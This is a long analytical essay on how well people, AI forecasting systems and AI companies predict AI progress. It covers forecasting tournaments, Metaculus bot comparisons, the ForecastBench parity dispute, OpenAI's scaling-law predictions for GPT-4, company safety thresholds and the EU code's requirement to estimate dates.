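Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. This was more than five times the largest gap between groups, so an organiser with a limited budget would gain more from combining several people's forecasts than from finding the right kind of forecaster. But the evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule was weak, and they did not beat trend extrapolation.

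### Near-term accuracy and long-term views

The tournament's organisers also wanted to know whether accuracy on near-term questions could show whose views on humanity's long-term dangers deserve more trust. It could not, because the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Forecasting accuracy and views on AI risk could still be related. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of a person's skill, and measurement errors push correlations towards zero. The measure also combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so the overall scores might not show a difference in views on AI risk between people who were right about AI benchmarks and people who were wrong. For now, though, neither optimists nor pessimists about AI can claim that the tournament's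 better forecasters agree with them.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030 and will test predictions made eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the surprisal will be 3.5 bits for the experts and 6.6 for the superforecasters.

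### Choosing the better research idea

People who plan AI experiments can't try every idea, so they often have to predict results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well specialists and AI models do this. The task was to pick which of two ideas with the same goal, such as two methods for getting a model to break its safety rules, had worked better. Both ideas came from the same published paper, so differences between laboratories could not affect the comparison. The correct answer was the idea that had performed better on more of the paper's benchmarks.

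The human test used 45 pairs from research on language models. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 specialists, five for each of five topics, who spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The panels' majority votes were right on 22 pairs (48.9%). An AI system was right on 29 (64.4%). It combined a version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained further on 6,000 earlier pairs with a program that searched for relevant papers. Choosing the best specialist on each topic after seeing the answers would have given 60%.

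The system beat the specialists by seven pairs, which is about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. This comparison alone is therefore weak evidence that the system was better. There is much stronger evidence that it had some skill, because it was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs.

The specialists do not appear to have shared a blind spot. On average, a specialist agreed with the panel's majority 75.1% of the time, not far above the 69% expected from five people tossing coins. If the specialists had shared a strong false belief, they would have agreed much more often and been right much less than half the time.

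The main danger in such a study is that the AI model already has access to the answers. Wen and colleagues used test pairs in which at least one idea appeared after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended. The search program could retrieve only papers from before that date, and the written descriptions left out results.

Another danger is that the system relies on a shortcut. Published papers usually report that the new method won, so always choosing the newer idea would often work. But the system was about as accurate when the older idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it. In a further test, it was right on 21 of 33 pairs with ideas that nobody had published. Using unpublished ideas removes the risk of leaks, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

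Models without the extra training did much worse. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% on the full set, and OpenAI's o3 did about the same or slightly better. Wen and colleagues describe these results as no better than guessing. That may be too harsh, because they asked each model twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored only 25%. A score near 50% could mean that the models had some skill but often changed their answers when the order changed.

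### Predicting a score from a description

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) studies a task closer to that of Leila's team, who had to predict a percentage. Its collection, PRECOG, has 2,290 benchmark results from published papers. For each result, a forecaster reads a description of the task, how the model was run and the scoring rule, then predicts the score from 0 to 100. The descriptions leave out the benchmark's name and all results.

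Six graduate students and a professor each predicted 20 scores:

| Forecaster | Average error | Correlation with the true scores |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the average score | 21.7 points | none |
| Seven researchers | 19.6 points | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 13.6 points | 0.69 |

The researchers had a skill score of 0.10 relative to guessing the average score, and GPT-5 scored 0.37. This baseline is slightly unfair to both, because nobody would know the average in advance. Seven researchers are too few to represent the field, but GPT-5's advantage is large, and GPT-5 needed no special training, unlike Wen and colleagues' system.

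Park and colleagues checked in several ways whether GPT-5 could have seen the answers. Its average error was 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024, which could have been in its training data, and 14.6 on results from 2025, which should have been too recent. If GPT-5 had been relying on memorized answers, it should have done better on the older results. Its ordinary web search could lead to about 70% of the papers that contained the answers, so the team replaced it with a search tool that excluded those papers.

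In the strictest test, in September 2025, GPT-5 predicted 79 results from new papers that search engines had not yet indexed. Its average error was 14.0 points with web search and 15.0 without. The average error fell to 9.3 points when its stated confidence was over 50%, but there were only 23 such predictions.

These predictions were mostly about how GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, would do on unfamiliar tests. A forecaster could get them right by judging how hard a test was, without knowing how fast AI improves. PRECOG therefore covers only part of what an evaluation team needs to predict when the model is new. GPT-5's predictions were already somewhat less accurate for GPT-4o than for the older GPT-4.

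### AI models against professional forecasters

Newer models have since surpassed those used in both studies. Metaculus has measured progress on more general questions by comparing AI programs, or bots, with its professional forecasters. The questions cover politics, business, science, sport and AI, and resolve within months.

*FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method used in early 2026. Ten professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their scores on other questions, so that luck on the shared ones could not affect the choice. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The bot team's score on a question was:

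score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for it)

A negative score means that the professionals did better. The average score can be converted into a typical ratio between the two probabilities. The scores for all six seasons are in Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability as a share of the professionals' |
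|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

In a year, the bots went from clearly worse than the professionals to nearly level with them. But the teams may not have been equally good in the summer. The reported p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the data are consistent with a true lead of about 6 points for either team. The best individuals were still human, though the number of professionals who beat every bot fell from nine of ten in the spring to four of ten in the summer.

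A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, far worse than the top ten. Many of the bots were weak. Many also probably made the same mistakes because they used the same or similar models, and taking the median can't remove shared mistakes. In the spring, Metaculus itself ran 65 of the bots with identical instructions.

*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that forecasters on Metaculus had given an AI win a 15% chance in July, during the contest. The result therefore carried 2.7 bits of surprisal and was another case of people underestimating AI.

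A single Cup is weaker evidence than the comparison of teams, because it has only about fifty questions and luck matters a lot. In the spring Cup, people took the first two places and an AI came third. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster de Neufville considers language models close to the best people on social and political questions, after writing a year earlier that they could not compete. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

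### The dispute over superforecaster parity

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI models with superforecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model by a modest margin. LEAP had asked its panel when AI would pass the superforecasters' score. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In 2022 superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than experts did, but on this question they gave an earlier date.

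The institute's blog post of February 2026 called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on this question. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected to the word "bullish". Good Judgment has a commercial interest in people believing that AI can't replace superforecasters, because it sells their predictions to governments and businesses. Its article pointed out that the full report, unlike the blog post, described doubts about what the milestone would mean. Many panelists had written that the benchmark favours AI because it has many questions about weather, sport and financial data. Others noted that organisers test new AI systems every two weeks, so one might eventually reach the milestone by luck.

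The blog post correctly reported that superforecasters gave the earliest date. But Good Judgment is right that this is weak evidence of how good they expected AI to be at forecasting in general, because someone who thinks a test is easy for AI should predict an early pass. The organisers could have avoided the dispute by also asking when AI would beat a team of superforecasters on new questions chosen by policymakers.

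The milestone may come before any of the three dates. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

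Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the superforecasters' answers dated from July 2024, when they worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

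Good Judgment's second objection was about copying market prices. ForecastBench shows AI models the market price on many questions, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the price they were shown, and that none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters with no real advantage would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price. Copying the market is therefore another simple rule that hardly anyone can beat on these questions, and matching superforecasters there is weak evidence of independent judgment.

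Good Judgment also cited a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. But when the event happens, a forecast of 92% scores only 0.12 bits worse than one of 100%, so this one decision is little evidence that superforecasters predict better than the market.

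The Metaculus comparison avoids several of these problems, because its professionals answered the same new questions as the bots at nearly the same time and could discuss them. Good Judgment cited these professionals as leading "by a large margin", but the 2026 results no longer support that. Those results are the best evidence that AI has come close to skilled human teams, at least on questions that resolve within a few months.

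### AI forecasts about AI

None of this shows that AI models can predict AI progress better than people do. Metaculus' overall scores combine questions about AI with questions about elections and petrol prices, so they could hide that each group is better on different topics, as the 2022 tournament's overall scores did. Metaculus also reminds its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This advice is sensible for most world events, but it would make forecasts on AI benchmarks too low.

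Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used two AI forecasting systems to estimate how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander did not accept these figures, partly because AI experts had outperformed superforecasters on AI before. His doubt is reasonable, but the experts did better mostly on questions about benchmark scores, which is weak evidence about who can predict a treaty.

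It is also unclear how much better than people AI forecasters can become. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events. They think chance limits how accurate any such forecast can be, and that people are already near that limit. The current near-tie fits their view, but we would also see one if AI were about to overtake people. A clear and lasting lead for the bots over the next few seasons would count against their view.

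In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI at least as good as top human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the kinds that still need testing. The organisers of a survey such as LEAP could test AI models on conditional forecasts, and on AI progress in general, by giving them the same questions, information and deadline as the panel and scoring their answers separately.

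## What do AI companies predict about their own models?

AI companies know details of an upcoming model that outsiders have to guess, such as how much computing power its training will use and how well smaller versions performed. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI used this knowledge to predict some of the model's results very accurately. Companies now set thresholds that trigger further tests, compare new models with past trends, and talk about the future in interviews. A European code of practice asks them to estimate when their models will become more dangerous.

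### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average surprisal of the pieces that really come next, so the loss falls as the predictions improve. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of internal code that was not in the training data. The formula was:

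L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the computing power used in training, and c is the loss that would remain no matter how much computing power OpenAI used. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls towards c as C grows. OpenAI fitted the curve to small models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using partial results, and the actual loss was very close to the prediction.

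Loss means little to users, so OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short programs in Python. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that solve it. Here the formula was:

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = αC^(−k)

Because α and k are positive constants, each tenfold increase in computing power shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor. For example, suppose a model with a ten-thousandth of the large model's computing power typically solves a problem in 1.8% of attempts, and one with a thousandth does so in 5%. The negative logarithms of these rates are 4.0 and 3.0, so a tenfold increase multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.75. Three more tenfold increases give 3.0 × 0.75³ = 1.27, which corresponds to a pass rate of 28%. But if the smaller model's true rate was 2.2%, the forecast falls to 23%, so an error of 0.4 points in measuring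 that model changes the forecast by 5 points.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them, and recorded its predictions for GPT-4 before training ended. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The method's main limitation is that it works only for problems that even the small models solve occasionally, since nobody can extrapolate from a pass rate of zero. A company worried that its next model might help someone build a weapon needs to predict abilities that small models don't have.

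The formula uses the average logarithm of a model's pass rates, which differs from an ordinary benchmark score. A model that always solves one problem and solves another in 1% of attempts has an average score of 50.5%, but its average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 10%. Outsiders also can't repeat the calculation, because OpenAI did not disclose how much computing power it used. Its charts show each small model's computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

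OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task that involves judging whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew larger, so a forecaster extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did better.

OpenAI did this work mainly because it could not tune such a large model by trial and error and needed training methods that behaved predictably at every size. It also called accurate prediction important for safety and said it planned to register predictions for various abilities before training future large models.

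### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Training reduces loss directly, and the loss averages over a vast number of small predictions, so chance has little effect on it. A benchmark usually gives credit only when a whole answer is right. If a task requires 20 correct steps, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes about 1% of such tasks, but at 95% it completes 36%. Someone who predicts 94% per step instead of 95% will forecast a score of 29%, which is seven points too low.

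Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, because the score also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. For example, a model might give the right answer a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong answer 25%, while a larger model gives them 40% and 45%. The larger model gives the right answer a higher probability but chooses the wrong one.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) urges researchers to design evaluations whose results they can reliably predict from scale. Other papers extend the formulas used for prediction. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) covers tests in which a model writes its own answer, and *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) accounts for the context a model receives with a task.

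Pretraining, the first stage of training, is also a poorer guide to the finished product than it was for GPT-4. OpenAI found that later training with human feedback did not, on average, change GPT-4's results on multiple-choice exam questions, so a forecast for the unfinished model was almost a forecast for the product. Todd attributes more recent progress to pretraining, reinforcement learning, the computing power a model uses while it answers, and the software that lets it act as an agent. A curve fitted only to pretraining leaves out the last three.

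### Thresholds are not forecasts

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and several other companies have published safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities and set out what the company will do if a model has them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how members of this industry body test for such abilities. Many developers set a trigger in advance for more thorough tests, such as a certain rise in benchmark scores or a length of time. They run these tests even if the model seems far from dangerous, to catch unexpected jumps that the usual benchmarks might miss.

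A trigger commits a company to respond to a result, but doesn't show how likely the company thought that result was. If Leila's team had agreed to run a laboratory trial whenever a model scored above 60%, nobody could tell from the rule whether the 62% surprised them. For that, they would also have had to write down beforehand how likely they thought the model was to score above 60%.

Some developers also try to estimate how a model's abilities might grow with better training or better use. The forum advises treating these projections as "indicative only" because AI development is so uncertain. That is sensible, but a company that kept and scored its old projections could report how large their errors usually are. The forum also suggests structured surveys that ask experts and forecasters how a demonstrated ability would change the chance of harm. Their answers would be conditional forecasts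 like those in METR's pilot.

### Models above the trend

Companies do compare new models with past trends. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, has a section on progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark measure that Cotra also forecast. According to *Overview*, a summary of the card, progress sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the analysts placed the change in trend. Cotra based the January forecast on 15.5 points a year, so the same speed-up from that rate would mean 29 to 67 points a year. Comparing the model's score with a prediction recorded before the test would have given a single measure of the surprise, without having to choose where the trend changed.

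Outside analysts also found an unusual jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post, concluded from the general index that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months.

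Anthropic attributed the faster progress to advances by its human researchers, according to *Overview*. The cause matters because one of Anthropic's safety thresholds covers only acceleration due to AI, and Anthropic itself judges the cause. It concluded that a later model, Claude Opus 5, did not cross this threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration".

A main finding of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is that AI research and development as a whole has not accelerated significantly. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily, but that Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. The company credited more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's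 help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile, though they may rest on different measures.

OpenAI's method for GPT-4 suggests a partial test of such explanations. If more computing power explains why Argon scored above the trend over time, a curve relating computing power to scores, fitted to earlier models, should have predicted its score before training. If Argon also scored above that curve, something else would have to explain the rest of the gain. The curve couldn't show whether that was better ideas from people or more help from AI, but it would limit how much either could explain.

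Anthropic also surveyed 18 of its own staff about Mythos Preview, and *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes the results. One respondent thought that the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't do so this time.

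Anthropic could score the four forecasts of 50% by doing the three months of work and testing the result. Its later assessment of Opus 5 counts somewhat against them. Anthropic judged Opus 5 comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at AI research, but "not close to substituting" for its scientists and engineers. This is only rough evidence, because it concerns a different model and the staff as a whole rather than beginners. If Anthropic discusses the answers with staff in future, it should publish the answers from before and after the discussion, since talking to a manager about a worrying answer could change it for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

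Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports. The first report under version 3 of its safety policy aims to assess catastrophic risk based on what Anthropic knows about its systems' abilities and safeguards. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the August 2026 edition also has a section on the future but covers events only up to 15 July. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI welcomes the reports for making the company more transparent, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. An outsider who held a dated copy of the company's predictions could at least confirm that it had made them before the tests.

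### The European duty to estimate dates

The EU's code of practice for AI providers is voluntary, as the European Commission explains, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Those that sign must set measurable tiers for each major risk, defined mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.

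The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also requires a forecast for each of these risks. A company that signs it must estimate, in its safety framework, when it reasonably foresees having a model that "exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by its existing models. The estimates can be time ranges or probability distributions, and they can draw on surveys or on forecasts that several companies make together. The company must also justify its estimates, including the underlying assumptions and uncertainties.

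After releasing a model, the company must use its best efforts to gather information relevant to these dates. It must also describe how the abilities of more advanced models may differ from those of the current one. The company reviews the framework at least once a year and logs every change, so a regulator can see how an estimate has changed. It gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five working days of its confirmation.

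These estimates are close to the recorded predictions that an evaluation team would want, but the rule on estimates doesn't require companies to score them. A separate rule comes closest by requiring safety margins to account for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", among other things. A company that had repeatedly reached tiers earlier than it predicted would presumably need a larger margin.

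The company also defines the tiers, sets the dates and decides whether a model has reached a tier. Its estimates can be so vague that they are nearly impossible to get wrong. For example, "between six months and five years" would hardly help anyone prepare. A forecast that gave a 20% chance of reaching a tier by June 2027, 50% by December 2027 and 80% by the end of 2028 would be much more useful, and easy to score.

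METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample document based mainly on the Code, has a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". A company that followed this layout would make its estimates easy to find and compare from year to year.

### Company leaders' public forecasts

Company leaders make predictions much more freely in interviews and essays, and assessments of their record differ. Todd found that they were the main group that overestimated AI over the 18 months to October 2026, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that events they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

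The January 2025 prediction by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis about a Millennium problem fits that rule, since the solution took between 1.1 and 1.7 times as long as he predicted. However, the rule covers anything that takes between one and three times as long as predicted, which is a wide range for a company that must have safeguards ready in time.

AI Forecast Ledger, a website that scores famous predictions, gives a much less favourable picture. By September 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had reached a verdict on five of its 11 predictions and judged that four of those had failed. Three of the four came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce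 in 2025.

These verdicts may be consistent with Todd's. The site judges each prediction at its deadline, so one that comes true three months late fails, as does one that never comes true. Todd measured how late the predictions were. The site also selects what it calls "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than most.

It also doesn't account for probabilities. The one success it lists is Yudkowsky's prediction of an Olympiad gold medal, but Yudkowsky had only put the chance above 16%. A forecast of 16% for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.71, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Leaders who predict something without giving a probability can't be scored properly until someone asks how sure they are.

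Amodei's prediction is also ambiguous. It could refer to one company's code or the world's, and to lines of code or finished changes. At Google DeepMind, according to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the production code in October 2026, but a person still steered or contributed to about 88% of the changes. AI could therefore write 90% of the code while nearly every change still needed a person. For anyone interested in programmers' jobs, it would be more useful for leaders to predict the share of changes that need no human help.

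Some leaders have since changed their forecasts. Hassabis's prediction of human-level AI in five to ten years, listed on the site, is still open. By October 2026, he expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. A fair record would keep and score both forecasts.

### Incentives to predict too much or too little

Bold claims attract publicity and investment, so a company that is raising money benefits if people believe that its next model will transform the economy. But leaders may also sincerely expect too much of their own work. OpenAI's revenue in late 2026 was about 20% lower than the company had hoped, and a company can overestimate its sales without trying to deceive investors.

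Todd's finding is some evidence that leaders' forecasts are not mainly publicity, since heavily exaggerated forecasts should have missed by more. But AI progress sped up in 2026, which could have made exaggerated forecasts turn out nearly right.

Formal estimates under the European code give companies a reason to err in the other direction, toward later dates. A company must act when it finds a risk unacceptable or can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become so. Before proceeding, it must take measures to keep the risk acceptable, which can mean restricting or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and repeating the risk analysis. Predicting that a model will soon reach a higher tier can therefore require a company to take these measures, while a distant date requires none at first.

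The effect of regulation on public statements is harder to predict. Warnings about powerful future models could lead to rules that a company dislikes, or to rules that it thinks its competitors would find harder to follow than it would.

If these incentives affect predictions, a company is likely to predict faster progress in interviews than in its official documents. The AI Office could check this by comparing the dates a chief executive predicts in public with the estimates in the company's framework. If they differ, the office could ask the company to explain why. A difference would not prove dishonesty, because the two predictions may concern different abilities.

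### Do forecasts change decisions?

Some critics doubt that forecasts change what companies do. A company can learn that its next model will probably be dangerous and build it anyway, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have retreated from earlier safety commitments. Even GovAI, which welcomed parts of Anthropic's revised policy, argued that it is better for companies to be honest about their constraints than to keep commitments they won't follow. If companies don't follow their own written commitments, an outsider's forecast is unlikely to influence them more.

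Some forecasters reply that they have already advised leading AI companies on decisions but can't give details. Outsiders therefore can't tell which decisions these were or whether the companies would have decided differently without the forecasts. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence that forecasting has made AI development safer. Some critics object to the work itself, because better advice might help companies build powerful AI faster. Others answer that companies need an accurate picture of how dangerous their models are, whatever one thinks of the companies.

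Supporters of this work cite Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially kept from the public. From the outside, a British government evaluation confirming the model's hacking ability seemed important to that decision. This suggests that companies respond to evidence from testing a finished model, but forecasters have to persuade them before that evidence exists.

A forecast is most likely to matter when preparations take a long time. Suppose new security measures take nine months to build, and a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a model will need them within that time. If it waits for the test before starting work, it accepts a 30% chance of having a dangerous model without adequate protection. At 2%, waiting might be reasonable. If the measures took a week, the company could wait for the test at either probability.

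Companies could find out how much forecasts influence them by writing down their plans for a model before and after seeing a forecast. If they published both versions after releasing the model, others could see which plans had changed and whether the forecast had been right.

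## Which assumptions do the misses expose?

When many forecasts miss in the same direction, the forecasters may have shared a false belief, or one unexpected event may have upset all their forecasts. To tell these apart, an analyst has to estimate how many separate misses there are, then check whether they occur where a particular assumption would produce them.

### How much does a run of misses prove?

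If forecasts are unbiased, each result has an even chance of landing above its median forecast. The chance that ten independent results all do so is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. For two results the chance is 1 in 4, which is no reason to suspect bias. Both chances double if the analyst would have found a run of overestimates equally striking.

AI results are rarely independent. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is about as informative as the mean of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent errors. With an average correlation of 0.44, ten misses are about as informative as two independent ones.

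Correlations of that size are plausible. Epoch AI notes that scores on OSWorld and FrontierMath are quite correlated with scores on the other three benchmarks in the 2025 survey, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying level of capability. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) shows that answers to most of the survey's questions were also positively correlated, so people who expected high scores on one benchmark tended to expect them on others.

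The most important event the misses had in common was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, and two to three times as fast after these models appeared in September 2024. A forecaster who failed to foresee this one change would have guessed too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons.

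If we count events instead of questions, there are perhaps three big surprises: Minerva in 2022, reasoning models in late 2024, and much more capable agents from late 2025 onward. Three underestimates in a row would happen by chance one time in eight. The evidence may be even weaker than that, because people are more likely to re-examine forecasts after a surprise.

The pattern of the misses is therefore more informative than their number. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants in the 2022 tournament who underestimated AI progress also overestimated progress on green hydrogen and carbon capture. General pessimism about technology would have made all of these forecasts too low, so something more specific must have misled the participants about AI.

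### Explanations before and after the event

Forecasters often explain their own misses, but several explanations usually fit a known result, and the forecaster can't easily tell which one is true. On Planned Obsolescence, for example, Cotra describes first blaming a missed forecast of AI companies' revenue on misreading the question, which asked for annualised revenue in December, not the total for 2025. This seemed to fit, since the total for the year was very close to the $17 billion Cotra had predicted. But Cotra then realised that the forecast must have come from multiplying the starting value, which was already annualised, so the misreading had not mattered.

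In January 2026, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggested in the episode behind *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* that more than half of AI's gains in 2025 might have come from letting models compute for longer on each question. If so, AI was on course to cost more than the people it might replace. Wiblin had largely abandoned this view by July, after an analysis of METR's tasks found that AI's cost stayed at about 3% of a person's as the tasks got longer. The models were writing more mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks.

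At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, saw about a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered the estimate to about 15% because the very fast progress that had seemed possible for 2025 had not happened. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised it to about 26% because several new models had done better than expected. Both updates had good reasons, but anyone who lowered their own forecasts because of the first post would have done so just before progress sped up.

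Reasons that forecasters write down beforehand are better evidence, because the outcome can't have influenced them. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains his answers to LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems. He gave a 2% chance that AI would help solve one by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. He had almost ruled out 2027 because of the two-year wait in the prize rules, and his forecast for 2030 was twice the panel's median. Without his reasons, readers could mistake the 2% for a serious underestimate of AI.

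Mayland had also done a pre-mortem, in which he imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. He thought the problems might be easier for a machine than they seem to people, or he might have believed too much of the hype about AI. He considered it more likely that he was underestimating progress, because Google DeepMind was already using AI on such work and the AI would not get worse. These remarks are much stronger evidence about his assumptions than they would be if he had made them after the Navier–Stokes proof.

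Forecasters who give similar numbers can also hold different beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute found that LEAP panelists who agreed on the direction of AI's effects often disagreed deeply about the reasons. Murphy and colleagues can look for such differences in 1.7 million words of rationales. Written reasons may not be the real ones, though, since a person may choose a number by instinct and then look for arguments to support it.

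### Expecting a return to the older trend

If a trend has recently become steeper, forecasters have to decide whether the faster pace will last. Those who expect it to slow will predict too low for as long as it continues, and their errors will grow with the length of the forecast.

In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, so Todd often chose a number about halfway between the two trends. Todd gives this as a big reason why early forecasts of the period were too low. Greenblatt also chose a middle figure later that year. According to Redwood Research, METR's time horizon had doubled every 210 days historically and every 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt expected it to double every 170 days from then on, partly because the 2025 figures could have come from a single jump when o3 was released.

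Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours, made in January 2026, also lay between the two trends (Planned Obsolescence, *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, 2026). The best model at the time, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 4.8 hours. Over thirteen months, doubling every seven months would bring that to about 17 hours, and doubling every four months, the recent pace, would bring it to about 46. On a log scale, Cotra's median was only a third of the way from the slower trend to the faster one. The forecast's 80th percentile was about 40 hours, so Cotra gave less than a 20% chance of reaching 46.

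A forecaster who thinks both trends equally likely should choose a median between them, even though it will be wrong whichever trend continues. Progress does sometimes return to an older pace. Wiblin points out that after Mythos Preview delivered about six months of progress in three, Anthropic's models improved at the earlier rate for the next two months. The jump may have come from training an unusually large model, which a company can do only occasionally. It was therefore reasonable to consider a slowdown in 2025, and the likely error was giving the faster trend too little weight.

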